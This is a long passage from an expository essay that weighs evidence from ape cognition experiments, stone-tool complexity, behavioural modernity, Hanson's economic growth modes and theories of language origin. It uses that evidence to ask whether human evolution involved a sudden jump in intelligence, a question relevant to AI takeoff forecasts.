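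Ten tasks concerned the physical world. In one, the experimenter hid a reward and then moved its hiding place, and the participant had to track the reward. In another, the participant had to work out from a noise where a reward was. The other six tasks concerned other individuals, and included following someone's gaze, understanding a pointing gesture, and solving a problem after watching someone else solve it. The scores are percentages of correct answers. "Theory of mind" means working out what others see, want or believe.

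| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and twice as well on the social ones. Tomasello and Moll (2010) stress this difference. If humans simply had more general intelligence, with better memory, faster learning and sounder inference of every kind, the children should have led by similar amounts on both sets of tasks.

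The results on individual tasks make the contrast less clear. The causality scores are equal only because the children beat the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks and did much worse on the last, a single trial in which 74% of chimpanzees and 23% of children used a stick to reach a reward. The social learning task had only three trials but accounts for about two-thirds of the children's lead on the social tasks. Without those two tasks, which make up four of the battery's 113 trials, the children would also lead on the physical tasks, by about 73% to 67%, though by less than on the social ones, where the scores would be about 68% to 49%.

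Also, 90% of the physical tasks can be answered correctly by guessing, but only a third of the social ones can. An animal that understood nothing would still get a third or a half of the answers right on most physical tasks, so real differences between species fall within a narrower range of scores.

### The cultural intelligence hypothesis

Herrmann and colleagues took the result as strong support for their cultural intelligence hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, humans evolved special skills for learning from others, communicating with them and reading their intentions, and these skills appear early in childhood. Children then use them to learn what their group knows, and most of the other abilities that set human adults apart develop from that learning. On this view, a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

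They suggest that the crucial social skills had probably not yet evolved in *Homo erectus* one to two million years ago. Its brain growth during childhood was more like a chimpanzee's, and its remains show few signs of elaborate cultural differences between groups. If they are right, hominins had brains about twice the size of a chimpanzee's before they had these skills, which is hard to reconcile with the view that brain volume explains human success.

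Herrmann and colleagues also acknowledge a rival explanation. The children led on three causality tasks as well as on the social ones, so the distinctive human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, such as another person's intention or an object rattling inside a closed cup. The researchers think this ability could still have evolved first for understanding people and spread to objects later, but they cannot determine the order from their data.

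AI Impacts treated individual ability and the sharing of innovations as competing explanations of human success. The cultural intelligence hypothesis combines them, because learning from a demonstration is itself an individual ability. The children do look radically superior at it, and evolution could easily have selected for it, since a young animal that copies its elders well finds food sooner and makes fewer dangerous mistakes. This result is the closest these experiments come to the evidence AI Impacts asked for, but it concerns copying and does not show a comparable gap in reasoning.

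The two kinds of ability may not have evolved separately either. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested a version of the hypothesis in which selection for social learning also makes animals better at solving problems alone. They compared zoo-living Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. The Sumatrans solved problems better and explored more cautiously. This is weak evidence that sociability was the cause, since the two species differ in other ways too. But if the hypothesis is right, selection for social learning could have raised general intelligence as a by-product.

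### Was the comparison fair?

The physical scores were similar partly because of the children's age. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) quotes the journal *Science* as saying that the team chose children whose physical skills would be about level with those of chimpanzees. Older children would presumably have outscored the chimpanzees on both the physical and the social tests. The comparison is still a fair test of the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which predicts only that at some age children match apes in physical skills and are already ahead in social ones. But the tie is not evidence that humans and chimpanzees have equal physical intelligence. A ten-year-old chimpanzee is approaching adulthood, while a child of two and a half has most of its development still to come.

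The children had advantages too. They had grown up among people, a parent stayed with them during the tests, and the experimenter belonged to their own species. The apes had also grown up in close contact with humans, though not in the same way as the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no significant difference when another ape replaced the human partner. They also measured how readily each participant approached new objects and people. The children were shyer than the apes, and bolder apes did no better on the social tasks, so nervousness does not seem to explain the apes' low social scores. But bolder apes did better on the physical tasks, which suggests that the tests may underrate timid apes' physical skills.

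Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. They offer this as a sign that the social tasks are relevant to life in human culture, but it also gives some support to the objection. If dogs do better because they are attuned to people, the social tasks may partly measure that attunement, which human children have plenty of.

Another difference is that the children had been talking for about a year. The blog Thinking as a Hobby (2008) complained that the experimenters should have tested them in silence. The blogger guessed that the children would then have done much worse, but offered no data. Speech could have helped the children on the physical tasks too, so it does not easily explain why their lead was so much larger on the social ones.

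Some later experiments suggest that chimpanzees have more social understanding than a theory-of-mind score of 40% implies. The review *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reports that chimpanzees look towards the place where another individual wrongly believes an object to be, even when the chimpanzees know it has gone. When passing on information, they also seem to take account of what group members can see. The 2007 battery did not include tests of either skill.

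A more serious problem emerged when researchers gave the battery to other animals. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are less than half the size of a chimpanzee's, and were surprised that the monkeys' results were largely comparable to the apes'. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar performance in a bird whose brain weighs about 15 grams. Either chimpanzees are no cleverer than baboons and ravens at problems of this kind, or the battery is too coarse to detect the difference, in which case it could also miss a real difference between chimpanzees and children.

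By 2020, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, researchers had used all or part of the battery on ten more primate species, four parrot species and a second sample of chimpanzees. Bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, gave results similar to those of the first apes. Most of this work tests new animals without repeating the comparison with children. A 2025 study, *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)*, doesn't repeat it either. It used the scores of 99 chimpanzees to look for links between cognition and brain wiring within the species. Researchers have therefore checked the children's half of the original finding much less than the apes' half.

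### A puzzle box for groups

The battery tested participants one at a time, so it could not show what they might achieve together. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave groups a box that opened in three stages. Sliding a door released a poor reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The rewards were carrot, apple and grape for the animals, and increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

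Thirty-five children aged three and four, in eight groups, had two and a half hours with the box, and 15 of them reached the third stage. Four groups of chimpanzees, 33 animals in all, had 30 hours, and one chimpanzee reached the third stage while four more reached the second. A group of capuchin monkeys had 53 hours, and two of them reached the second stage but none reached the third.

To test whether the chimpanzees had lacked a good example to copy, Dean and colleagues trained one female from each of four other groups to open the box completely. They report that a trained female demonstrated the full solution about 150 times in an average three-hour session, but her companions did little better than the untrained groups.

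The children treated the box as a shared activity. On 23 occasions one child told another what to do, as in "push that button there", and on 215 occasions a child gave away a sticker. Dean and colleagues saw no comparable teaching or giving by the chimpanzees or capuchins. Only the children copied the previous user's action more often than they did something different. All 15 children who reached the third stage had been taught, had been given stickers or had mostly copied, while seven of the eight who never opened the first stage had none of these advantages. Dean and colleagues found little evidence that the other species were held back because animals stole rewards, high-ranking animals bullied others or animals were content with the easy reward.

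These are correlations, and a child who is keen on the box will probably watch more and attract more help. Dean and colleagues thought this kind of hidden cause was unlikely, because the teaching and gifts came from other children. But they had not tested any children alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children’s cumulative cultural learning*, gave the same box to 35 children of the same age, one at a time, for up to twenty minutes each. Nine of them reached the third stage without help or anyone to copy.

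So the final solution did not depend on teaching, copying or sharing. More children reached it in groups (15) than alone (9), but the difference could be due to chance. Being in a group had its clearest effect on the first stage, which 27 of the 35 children in groups opened, compared with 16 of the 35 who worked alone. Of the children who opened the first stage, 56% went on to the last stage in both conditions (15 of 27 in groups and 9 of 16 alone). Reindl and colleagues suggest that being in a group may mainly have encouraged children to try the box.

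A box that some four-year-olds can open by themselves does not test cumulative culture in the strict sense. Reindl and colleagues note that the experiment still fits a looser definition, which only requires that a skill improve step by step through learning and innovation. Their result makes it less likely that social learning explains the children's success and more likely that the children were individually better than the chimpanzees, since a quarter of the children tested alone solved in twenty minutes what only one of 33 chimpanzees had solved in thirty hours.

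The children may have been better problem-solvers or known more about buttons and dials from playing with toys. The experimenter also told the children tested alone that the box contained three kinds of stickers, each better than the last, while the chimpanzees had to find out for themselves and compete with their companions for a turn. However, the chimpanzees had experience with other puzzle boxes, and the trained females showed that a chimpanzee could learn every step.

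Victoria Horner, a primatologist quoted in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, thinks the chimpanzees' failure was a matter of degree. She argues that they can imitate and help one another, and may sometimes teach, but need longer to invent a new behaviour and more demonstrations to spread it. She does not think the experiment showed that chimpanzees totally lack cumulative culture. The answer also depends on evidence from the wild, which is disputed.

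### The chimpanzee who remembered numbers

On one memory test, a chimpanzee seemed to beat adult humans. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) described six chimpanzees that could touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. The test measured working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time while using it. In its hardest version, five numerals appeared in scattered positions for 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to explore the screen. White squares then covered the numerals, and the participant had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. Someone guessing would succeed about once in 120 attempts.

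Nine university students made more mistakes as the display time grew shorter, and so did Ai, the best of the adult chimpanzees. Her young son Ayumu did about as well at 210 milliseconds as at 650, and he beat the students at the two shorter display times. In Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, Matsuzawa speculated that human ancestors lost this sharp memory in an evolutionary trade-off for abilities such as language.

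The students had much less practice than Ayumu. Each did one session of 50 trials, while he did ten such sessions after long experience of an easier version without a time limit. When Cook and Wilson (2010) gave two students adequate practice, both substantially outperformed him. This result removes the main reason for the claim that humans lost anything. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins admits that he repeated the claim on his blog in 2012 without knowing that it had already been undermined.

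Chimpanzees still look capable after the correction. Elizabeth Brannon, a psychologist quoted in Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*, thought the original scores showed more similarity than difference between the species. A later experiment avoided the problem of unequal training by having chimpanzees search a set of boxes without returning to any they had already chosen. The best remembered at least four boxes, according to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees’ working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven. Christoph Voelter, quoted in Seed Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, compares their performance to that of seven-year-old children. Remembering locations is only one use of working memory, and adults do better than seven-year-olds. Still, humans do not seem to be far better than chimpanzees at this basic cognitive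 ability, despite having much larger brains.

### What a test of toddlers leaves out

The argument depends mostly on how adult humans compare with adult apes, especially in abstract thought. The battery had no tasks that required algebra, planning a harvest or reasoning about a hypothetical case, because no two-year-old could have attempted them. A small difference at that age could grow into a large one as the brain matures. By two and a half, a child's brain has reached roughly four-fifths of its adult volume, well over twice the volume of a chimpanzee's, so its size is not what holds toddlers back. But much of its wiring is still immature, and the child has little experience.

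The social learning that gives small children their lead is still less developed than an adult's. Reindl, Apperly and colleagues (2017), in *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information*, found that children aged four to six could copy a design beyond what they would invent alone, even without seeing anyone make it. But Reindl and Tennie (2018), in *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, found that young children passing a building task along a chain did not accumulate improvements of their own. Children at this age can learn from cumulative culture before they can add to it, so testing them may miss much of what adults contribute.

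Testing adults would bring back the influence of culture, which testing toddlers was meant to avoid. An adult who outscores a chimpanzee at arithmetic is using number words and written symbols that other people invented over thousands of years. Herrmann and colleagues cite a study of spatial thinking in which young children shared the preferences of great apes, but older children had those of their own culture. Culture had apparently changed how they thought as well as what they knew. Nobody can ethically raise children without culture to see how they would reason at twenty, so no test at any age can measure mature human ability apart from culture.

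Giving apes some human culture is easier, and the memory experiments did a little of this by teaching Ai and the other chimpanzees to put nine numerals in order. Children who learn the same numerals go on within a few years to multiplication and fractions, which no chimpanzee has mastered, so access to culture cannot explain the whole difference. The children may get further because they reason better, learn better from teachers, or can talk about what they are doing, and the tests do not separate these explanations.

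## Three million years of stone tools

Psychologists cannot test an adult who grew up without culture, but archaeologists can study hominins who had very little of it. Stone tools are the best evidence of when that changed, because stone does not rot and hominins have been flaking it for at least 3.3 million years. Rapid technological progress as brains grew would fit a jump in returns to intelligence. If technology also advanced rapidly while brains were not growing, something else must explain part of human success.

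### Counting the steps

The simplest way to make a stone tool is to hit one rock, called the core, with another and use the sharp flake that comes off. More elaborate methods add steps, such as heating the stone so that it flakes more easily or trimming the flake's edge afterwards. In the Levallois method, the toolmaker shapes the core so that the next flake comes off in a planned form.

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured complexity by counting such steps. According to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*, they ranked 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites. They worked from other archaeologists' published descriptions. Paige and Perreault (2023), in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, had defined 33 kinds of step and the evidence needed to record each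 one. They recorded only whether each kind of step occurred, so striking fifty flakes in the same way counts once. The count therefore measures the variety of techniques more than the amount of work.

To argue that a tool required cumulative culture, Paige and Perreault needed to know how complex tools can become without it. Their baseline was the tools of living primates such as chimpanzees and the results of two flaking experiments. In one, people with no experience of stone tools had to work out for themselves how to make them. In the other, the experimenters repeatedly struck large flakes from random points on a core. The baseline technologies usually took one to six steps. Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, points out that random flaking can produce something shaped like an early hand-axe, so the shape alone does not prove that anybody passed on a design.

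The ranges below come from Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* and Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

| Years ago | Steps in a sequence | Compared with the baseline of 1–6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3–1.8 million | 2–4 | Within it |
| 1.8 million–600,000 | 4–7 | Overlaps it and slightly exceeds it |
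| After 600,000 | 5–18 | Often far above it |

Paige and Perreault concluded that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago, which may be before the Neanderthal line split from our own. The tools of both species are consistent with an origin before the split. Neanderthal tools took nine to thirteen steps to make, and some Neanderthal stone points were more complex than the blades *Homo sapiens* was making at about the same time.

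### How sudden was the rise?

The increase from 7 steps to 18 in the table may not have been sudden, because the last row covers 600,000 years. The most complex tool Scientific American mentions, a blade from Finland that took 19 steps to make (one more than the university's maximum), is only about 10,000 years old.

The midpoints of the ranges give a rough idea of how far complexity departed from its earlier trend. It rose from about 3 steps around 2.55 million years ago to about 5.5 steps around 1.2 million years ago. If 11 steps, the middle of the Neanderthal range, was typical of 100,000 years ago, complexity by then was about 1.9 million years ahead of a straight line through the two earlier points, and about 440,000 years ahead of an exponential curve through them. Either lead is a large discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. This is some of the better evidence for a jump in hominin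 evolution, although two rough midpoints are a poor basis for a trend and the rise took about 20,000 generations.

Paige was less certain in his 2022 dissertation, which compared 1,197 collections of tools. The best-supported dates for a speed-up fell within the last million years, but he warned that uncertain dates, errors in measuring the technology and the large number of recent sites could affect the result. Archaeologists are more likely to find an unusually complex tool from a period with many sites. He also concluded in the dissertation that hominins were relying on cumulative culture by about two million years ago. The later estimate of "at least" 600,000 years is compatible with this, but the difference of 1.4 million years leaves the starting date very uncertain.

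Even a steady rise in the number of steps could have had an accelerating effect. There are 40,920 ways to choose four of the 33 kinds of step, and about 93 million ways to choose ten. Most combinations would be useless or impossible, but toolmakers who could manage ten steps instead of four had more than 2,000 times as many to explore. A moderate improvement in memory or teaching could therefore have made many new designs possible.

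Tool complexity rose at roughly the same times as the two phases of brain growth that Gingerich found, which began about 2.0 million and 700,000 years ago. This timing gives some support to a link between brains and technology. But Arizona State University describes the possibility that tools came first, and that hominins who depended on them to get meat and marrow then evolved larger brains and longer lives. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) reviews evidence for a loop in which tools changed which bodies and brains natural selection favored, and those bodies and brains made better tools possible. If there was such a loop, the growth in technology does not measure the return on brain size alone.

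### What stone leaves out

Stone tools were only part of early technology. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution and was not involved in the 2024 work, told Scientific American that rope, nets and wooden structures may have involved cumulative culture before 600,000 years ago without leaving a trace. The few surviving finds in other materials suggest that technology developed over a long period. In Key's chronology, hominins were regularly making bone tools by 1.5 million years ago, using fire by 780,000 years ago, and making wooden spears and digging sticks by 400,000 years ago.

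The dataset also has no entries from South America, West Africa, or Asia beyond its western edge, partly because archaeologists there tend to write a different kind of report. Paige and Perreault add that archaeologists usually describe the most sophisticated tools at a site in more detail than the plain ones. This could make some collections look more complex than they were, though it is hard to say which periods it affects most.

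The baselines may also be too high for early hominins. The novices in the experiment had modern brains and had used knives all their lives, so they knew what they were trying to make. In *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools* (2021), chimpanzees without such experience did not make any. The oldest stone tools may therefore have been beyond a chimpanzee even though they took only two to four steps. Paige also describes an experiment in which modern people made simple flakes more efficiently after being taught, so hominins could have benefited from learning from one another even when making these tools.

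A statistical estimate by Key dates the first stone flaking by hominins to about 3.9 million years ago, well before the oldest surviving examples. If the estimate is right, hominins first departed from ape technology almost two million years before the main growth in brain size.

### The dispute over behavioural modernity

The Stone Age contains another possible sudden jump. Cave paintings, carved figures, ornaments and finely made bone tools are far more common in the archaeological record from about 45,000 years ago, especially in Europe. Archaeologists infer from them abilities such as symbolic thought and planning far ahead, which they call "behavioural modernity". The people who made these things looked no different from people who had lived much earlier.

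The anthropologist Richard Klein attributes this to a genetic change around 50,000 years ago. He proposes that it reorganised the brain without enlarging it, made fully modern language possible, and allowed *Homo sapiens* to spread across the world and replace other hominins. This would be the clearest case in human evolution of the kind of jump that some AI forecasters expect, since a small change to an existing brain would have transformed what people could do.

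Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks rejected this account in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000). They argued that archaeologists had mistaken the arrival of *Homo sapiens* in Europe for the origin of modern behaviour. In Africa, the supposed signs of modernity, including blades, bone points, pigments and long-distance exchange, appeared in different places and at different times over more than 200,000 years. Later discoveries have strengthened their case, including shell beads about 140,000 years old from a cave in Morocco.

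Genetics also poses a problem for Klein's proposal. The ancestors of some southern African peoples began to separate from other human populations well over 100,000 years ago, yet their descendants have the same capacity for language and art as everybody else. A mutation that arose 50,000 years ago could have spread quickly within a single population. By the formula Yudkowsky uses, a mutation with a 10% advantage takes only about 4,600 years to spread through 10,000 people. But it is harder to explain how the mutation reached every population already living apart, since that would have required later mixing.

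Recent work on tools mostly favours a gradual account. In *Back(s) to basics*, Delpiano, Gravina and Peresani (2024) reviewed tools with one edge deliberately blunted, which some archaeologists treat as a sign of modern behaviour. They found that such tools appeared relatively early and developed along with other changes in stone technology. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d’Errico (2025) assessed what kind of teaching or imitation people would have needed to pass on each of 103 Stone Age skills and customs. They infer that hominins could explain things to one another effectively by at least 600,000 years ago, and that another important change occurred between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. They acknowledge that these estimates depend on modern researchers' judgements of what is hard to learn, but neither date matches Klein's.

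But the burst of art was probably real. Colagè and d'Errico cite a test by Kelly, Mackie and Kandel, who found that better preservation could not explain the rapid increase in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago. They also cite Stibbard-Hawkes's work on present-day African foragers, who leave few lasting symbolic objects despite having entirely modern minds. So people could evidently have had the ability long before they produced much that archaeologists would find.

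Changes in contact between groups could explain a burst without a change in the brain. A study covered by The New York Times (2025) found that humans began living in a wider range of environments about 70,000 years ago, some 20,000 years before their main migration out of Africa. Andrea Manica, one of the researchers, doubted that "one magical adaptation" was responsible. He speculated that people who could cross difficult terrain met other groups more often and exchanged ideas, which helped them live in still more places.

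### Cumulative culture in other animals

Several results published in 2024 weakened one reason to expect a threshold, the claim that only humans can learn what they could not have invented. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 sanctuary chimpanzees in Zambia a puzzle box that dispensed peanuts. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold open a spring-loaded drawer, put the ball in and let the drawer close. None solved it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned from them.

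In Dean and colleagues' experiment with a three-stage puzzle box, by contrast, a trained chimpanzee's companions learned little from her. The tasks differed, but the chimpanzees in Zambia also had about two months with a demonstrator instead of a few hours. The new result fits Victoria Horner's view that the difference between humans and chimpanzees is one of degree.

Alice Bridges and colleagues found something similar in bumblebees, whose brains are smaller than a grain of rice. Bees had to push a blue tab aside, which earned them nothing, before they could push a red tab and reach sugar water. Untrained colonies failed to learn this in up to 24 days. The researchers could teach demonstrators only by temporarily adding a reward for the first step, but five of 15 bees that foraged alongside a demonstrator learned the whole sequence without that reward. The study shows that an animal does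 not need a large brain to learn something too difficult to invent alone. It does not show that bees improve on what they learn, and bees in the wild would have no human trainer.

Contact between groups may also help wild chimpanzees acquire complex tool use. Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared genetic traces of past migration with foraging behaviour at 35 sites across Africa. Genetically linked populations were more likely to share the most complex behaviours, in which chimpanzees use several tools in sequence, for example to dig into a termite nest and then fish out the insects. Simpler behaviours were much less closely associated with genetic links. This pattern would fit if simple tools are easy to reinvent, while complex ones spread when females bring their skills to new groups. The correlation cannot prove this explanation, since related populations may also live in similar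 habitats.

Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman proposed in 2024 that human culture is special because it is open-ended, not because it is cumulative. In their account, other animals can accumulate changes over generations but eventually stop, because they can handle only a limited range of behaviours. Humans can combine steps into longer sequences with goals inside other goals, such as making a tool to make another tool, so they have no obvious stopping point.

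If Morgan and Feldman are right, there was still a threshold, but it affected only whether accumulation continued. That fits Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with a chain reaction better than it fits a sudden improvement in individual intelligence.

### Comparing only the end points

By 300,000 years ago, when the oldest known *Homo sapiens* lived, hominins were making stone tools about twice as complex as the ones chimpanzees use to crack nuts, according to Scientific American. They also had fire and wooden spears. Their lead over chimpanzees was clear, but much smaller than that of an industrial society with computers and aircraft. The rest of the lead appeared while people's brains changed comparatively little.

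Measured by population, most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees is recent. A commonly used estimate by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones puts the human population at about four million just before farming began. If there are 300,000 wild chimpanzees today, there were about 13 human foragers then for every chimpanzee now, and there are about 27,000 people for every chimpanzee today. Counted in doublings, about a quarter of the present ratio developed before farming and three-quarters in the last 12,000 years. Chimpanzees were more numerous before people destroyed much of their habitat, and using a higher figure for them makes the share from before farming even smaller.

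Comparing geographic ranges gives a different answer. In a 2026 study, Charles Perreault compared the human range with those of about 6,000 species of land mammal. Scientific American reports that humans occupy as much land as all the others combined, and that the next most widespread species, the grey wolf, covers half as much as humans do. According to IFLScience's *How did humans take over the planet*, Perreault estimates that biological evolution would normally need about 88 million years to produce the diversity that culture produced in roughly 300,000.

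AI Impacts suggested testing claims of a great leap on broad measures that also apply to other species, and humans look exceptional on one of these, geographic range. They were exceptional even before farming, since foragers had already reached Australia, the Arctic and the Americas. Range alone does not show what caused this success. Mesoudi told Scientific American that culture was probably a key to it, but that the explanation might turn out to be cooperation, language, individual intellect or some mixture.

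Most of the apparent jump in population, and nearly all of the jump in machinery, therefore comes from comparing only chimpanzees and industrial humans, but the jump in range does not. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that chimpanzees would not have built factories even with another 300,000 years. People 300,000 years ago may already have had nearly all the ability they needed, while their descendants had not yet accumulated enough knowledge to use it. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that hominins crossed a threshold, but it also means that crossing it had little visible effect for most of our species' history, and that the speed of later change depended on how fast knowledge and population could grow.

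### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, who debated takeoff with Yudkowsky in 2008, had earlier found a pattern in that growth. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, studied world product, the total value of everything people produce, over two million years. For most of that time the figures are really estimates of population, because nearly everybody lived close to subsistence. He modelled the history as a series of "growth modes", each with its own steady rate of growth. His preferred version has three:

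| Mode | Time for the economy to double | Becomes the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The farming economy grew about 250 times faster than the hunting economy, and the industrial mode grows about 140 times faster than farming. To combine an old mode of size *x* with a new one of size *y*, Hanson used the formula

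(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

When *a* is 1, this adds the two. A higher *a* makes the change of pace sharper, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting value was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson suggests that farming replaced hunting because both needed the same land, while industry and farming helped each other to grow.

He then reasoned that if another transition sped up growth by a factor similar to the earlier ones, the world economy would double every one to three weeks. He thought such a transition was likely within a century, and suggested computers that replace most human labour as one possible cause.

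A transition of this kind changes the growth rate without a sudden rise in the level. Doubling in 909 years means growing less than 0.08% a year, or about 2% in a generation, which no early farmer could have noticed. The first doubling brought as much growth as hunters would have achieved in 224,000 years. By that measure, the transition would be an enormous discontinuity, even though nothing sudden happened in anybody's lifetime.

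Hanson's series has 54 data points, but only two are earlier than 10,000 BC. They put the population at about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC, based mostly on genetic evidence and rough estimates. One can draw an exponential curve through any two positive numbers, and genetic studies had only failed to rule out steady growth, so the claim that the hunter population grew at a steady rate has little direct support.

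The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of model. Hanson tried a sum of four exponential curves, which had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for his preferred model. The four-curve model implies that the next doubling time could be anywhere from about 18 days to four years. When he fitted both models only to data from before 1900, the four-curve model predicted that the economy would grow by a factor of 35 over the following century, and his preferred model predicted a factor of 22. The actual factor was 37.

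The preferred model has done no better since then. It predicts that growth will move gradually towards a doubling every 6.3 years, or about 12% a year, but the world economy still grows by only about 3% a year. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes growth as roughly constant since 1900, after speeding up over earlier history. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* adds that the earlier speed-up could have been one continuous acceleration instead of a series of separate modes. In that case, there would be no past transitions from which to predict the next one.

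Even if the modes are real, there are only two transitions between them, to farming and to industry. Hanson adds the growth of animal brains over 550 million years to the comparison, but he admits that brain size is not a form of economic output. Neither farming nor industry required a more intelligent species, yet the economy grew tens of thousands of times faster under industry than under hunting. These transitions are a good reason to take a sharp acceleration of the economy seriously, but they give little support to the prediction that it will come from a jump in intelligence near the human level.

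## The origin of language

Language is the most likely candidate for a single decisive step in human evolution. Every known human society has it, and no other living species has anything close to it. It lets people tell one another about things that are absent, past or imaginary, so a discovery can outlive the person who made it. That could help explain why technology and population grew so much while brains changed comparatively little. If one mutation produced language, human evolution would include at least one real jump.

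### One mutation

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick defend a sudden origin of language in their book *Why Only Us* (2016). They think the core of grammar is one operation, Merge, which takes two items and makes a set of them. In the sentence "Ann bought the book", Merge joins "the" and "book" into {the, book}. This set counts as a single item, so Merge can join it with "bought" to make {bought, {the, book}}, and then join the result with "Ann". The whole sentence can go inside a longer one, such as "Tom thinks Ann bought the book", and so on without limit. Linguists use the term recursion for an operation's ability to apply to its own results.

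In Berwick and Chomsky's account, a mutation rewired the brain of one person in Africa, and Merge spread to the whole species before *Homo sapiens* left the continent. They argue for a single mutation mainly because Merge seems to be all or nothing, since a speaker either can keep combining elements without limit or cannot. They also think there was too little time for several mutations to arise and spread. In their view, Merge first helped people think and speech came later, so the first carrier could benefit from it without anyone to talk to.

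### Many small steps

The psychologists Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom made the classic case for a gradual origin in 1990. They argued that grammar has many specialised parts that work together to convey meaning, much as the parts of an eye work together to form an image. Natural selection is the only known process that builds such complex systems, and it builds them in steps that are each useful. Partial grammars are useful today to toddlers, tourists and speakers of pidgins, the simplified languages that people improvise when they have no language in common. These speakers all have modern brains, though, so they don't show that hominins ever used partial grammars.

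Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, dispute the inference that Merge must have evolved in a single step because the operation itself is indivisible. They quote Berwick and Chomsky's claim that "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield", and reply that this may be true of Merge mathematically, but a simple computation can depend on a complicated arrangement of brain cells, which many genes help to build. Half-walking on two legs is also hard to imagine, but that is no reason to attribute upright walking to one mutation. Martins and Boeckx know of no new behaviour in any species that came from a single mutation.

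They also suggest that hominins might first have been able to put one clause inside another, as in "the cat the dog chased escaped". Later, hominins might have managed sentences that take more memory because the links between words cross, as they do in Swiss German.

In *All or nothing*, Berwick and Chomsky (2019) accept the general point about simple computations and agree that many steps came before Merge, but they reject the two-step route. They argue that each of its stages is Merge with an added restriction on which items may combine, so both are more complicated than Merge. They add that the ranking of sentence patterns by the memory they require applies to words in a fixed order, while Merge builds unordered sets.

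Their reply does count against that route, but the operation that is simplest to write down is not always the easiest to evolve. A hominin with a poor memory might have been able to join two words but not to join the result with a third. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* makes the related objection that "Merge" just means "combine" and that linguists have added several separable properties to it, including joining exactly two items and repeating without limit.

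The earlier steps matter more for the argument about apes and AI. Even if a single mutation produced Merge, it came late, in a brain that many other changes had prepared. The same mutation in a chimpanzee would presumably not have given it language.

### How likely is one large mutation?

In *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020) tested the claim that there was no time for several mutations. For the sake of argument, they accepted Berwick and Chomsky's premises: a window of about 100,000 years, a breeding population of no more than about 15,000, and an advantage that does not depend on how many other people have the mutation. They considered advantages of up to *s* = 1, at which carriers leave twice as many surviving offspring as everybody else. They then separated the probability that a mutation of a given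 size occurs from the probability that, once it does, it spreads to everyone.

A huge mutation does well at spreading. In a population of this size, its chance from a single carrier is close to

1 − e^(−2*s*/(2+*s*))

which is about 49% when *s* is 1. But huge mutations hardly ever occur. Evolutionary theory suggests that the sizes of beneficial mutations follow an exponential distribution, in which small advantages are common and large ones very rare. De Boer and colleagues set the average advantage at 1/30, a little more than the 1/53 to 1/37 they estimated from experiments on viruses. The chance that a beneficial mutation has an advantage of 1 or more is then e^(−30), or about one in ten trillion.

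They also simulated mutations arriving one after another until the combined advantage reached 1. A single mutation was extremely unlikely to reach 1 alone, but almost every run included at least one fairly large mutation, with an advantage between 10% and 40%. Under these assumptions, a successful mutation adds about 7% on average, so reaching 1 takes around fifteen.

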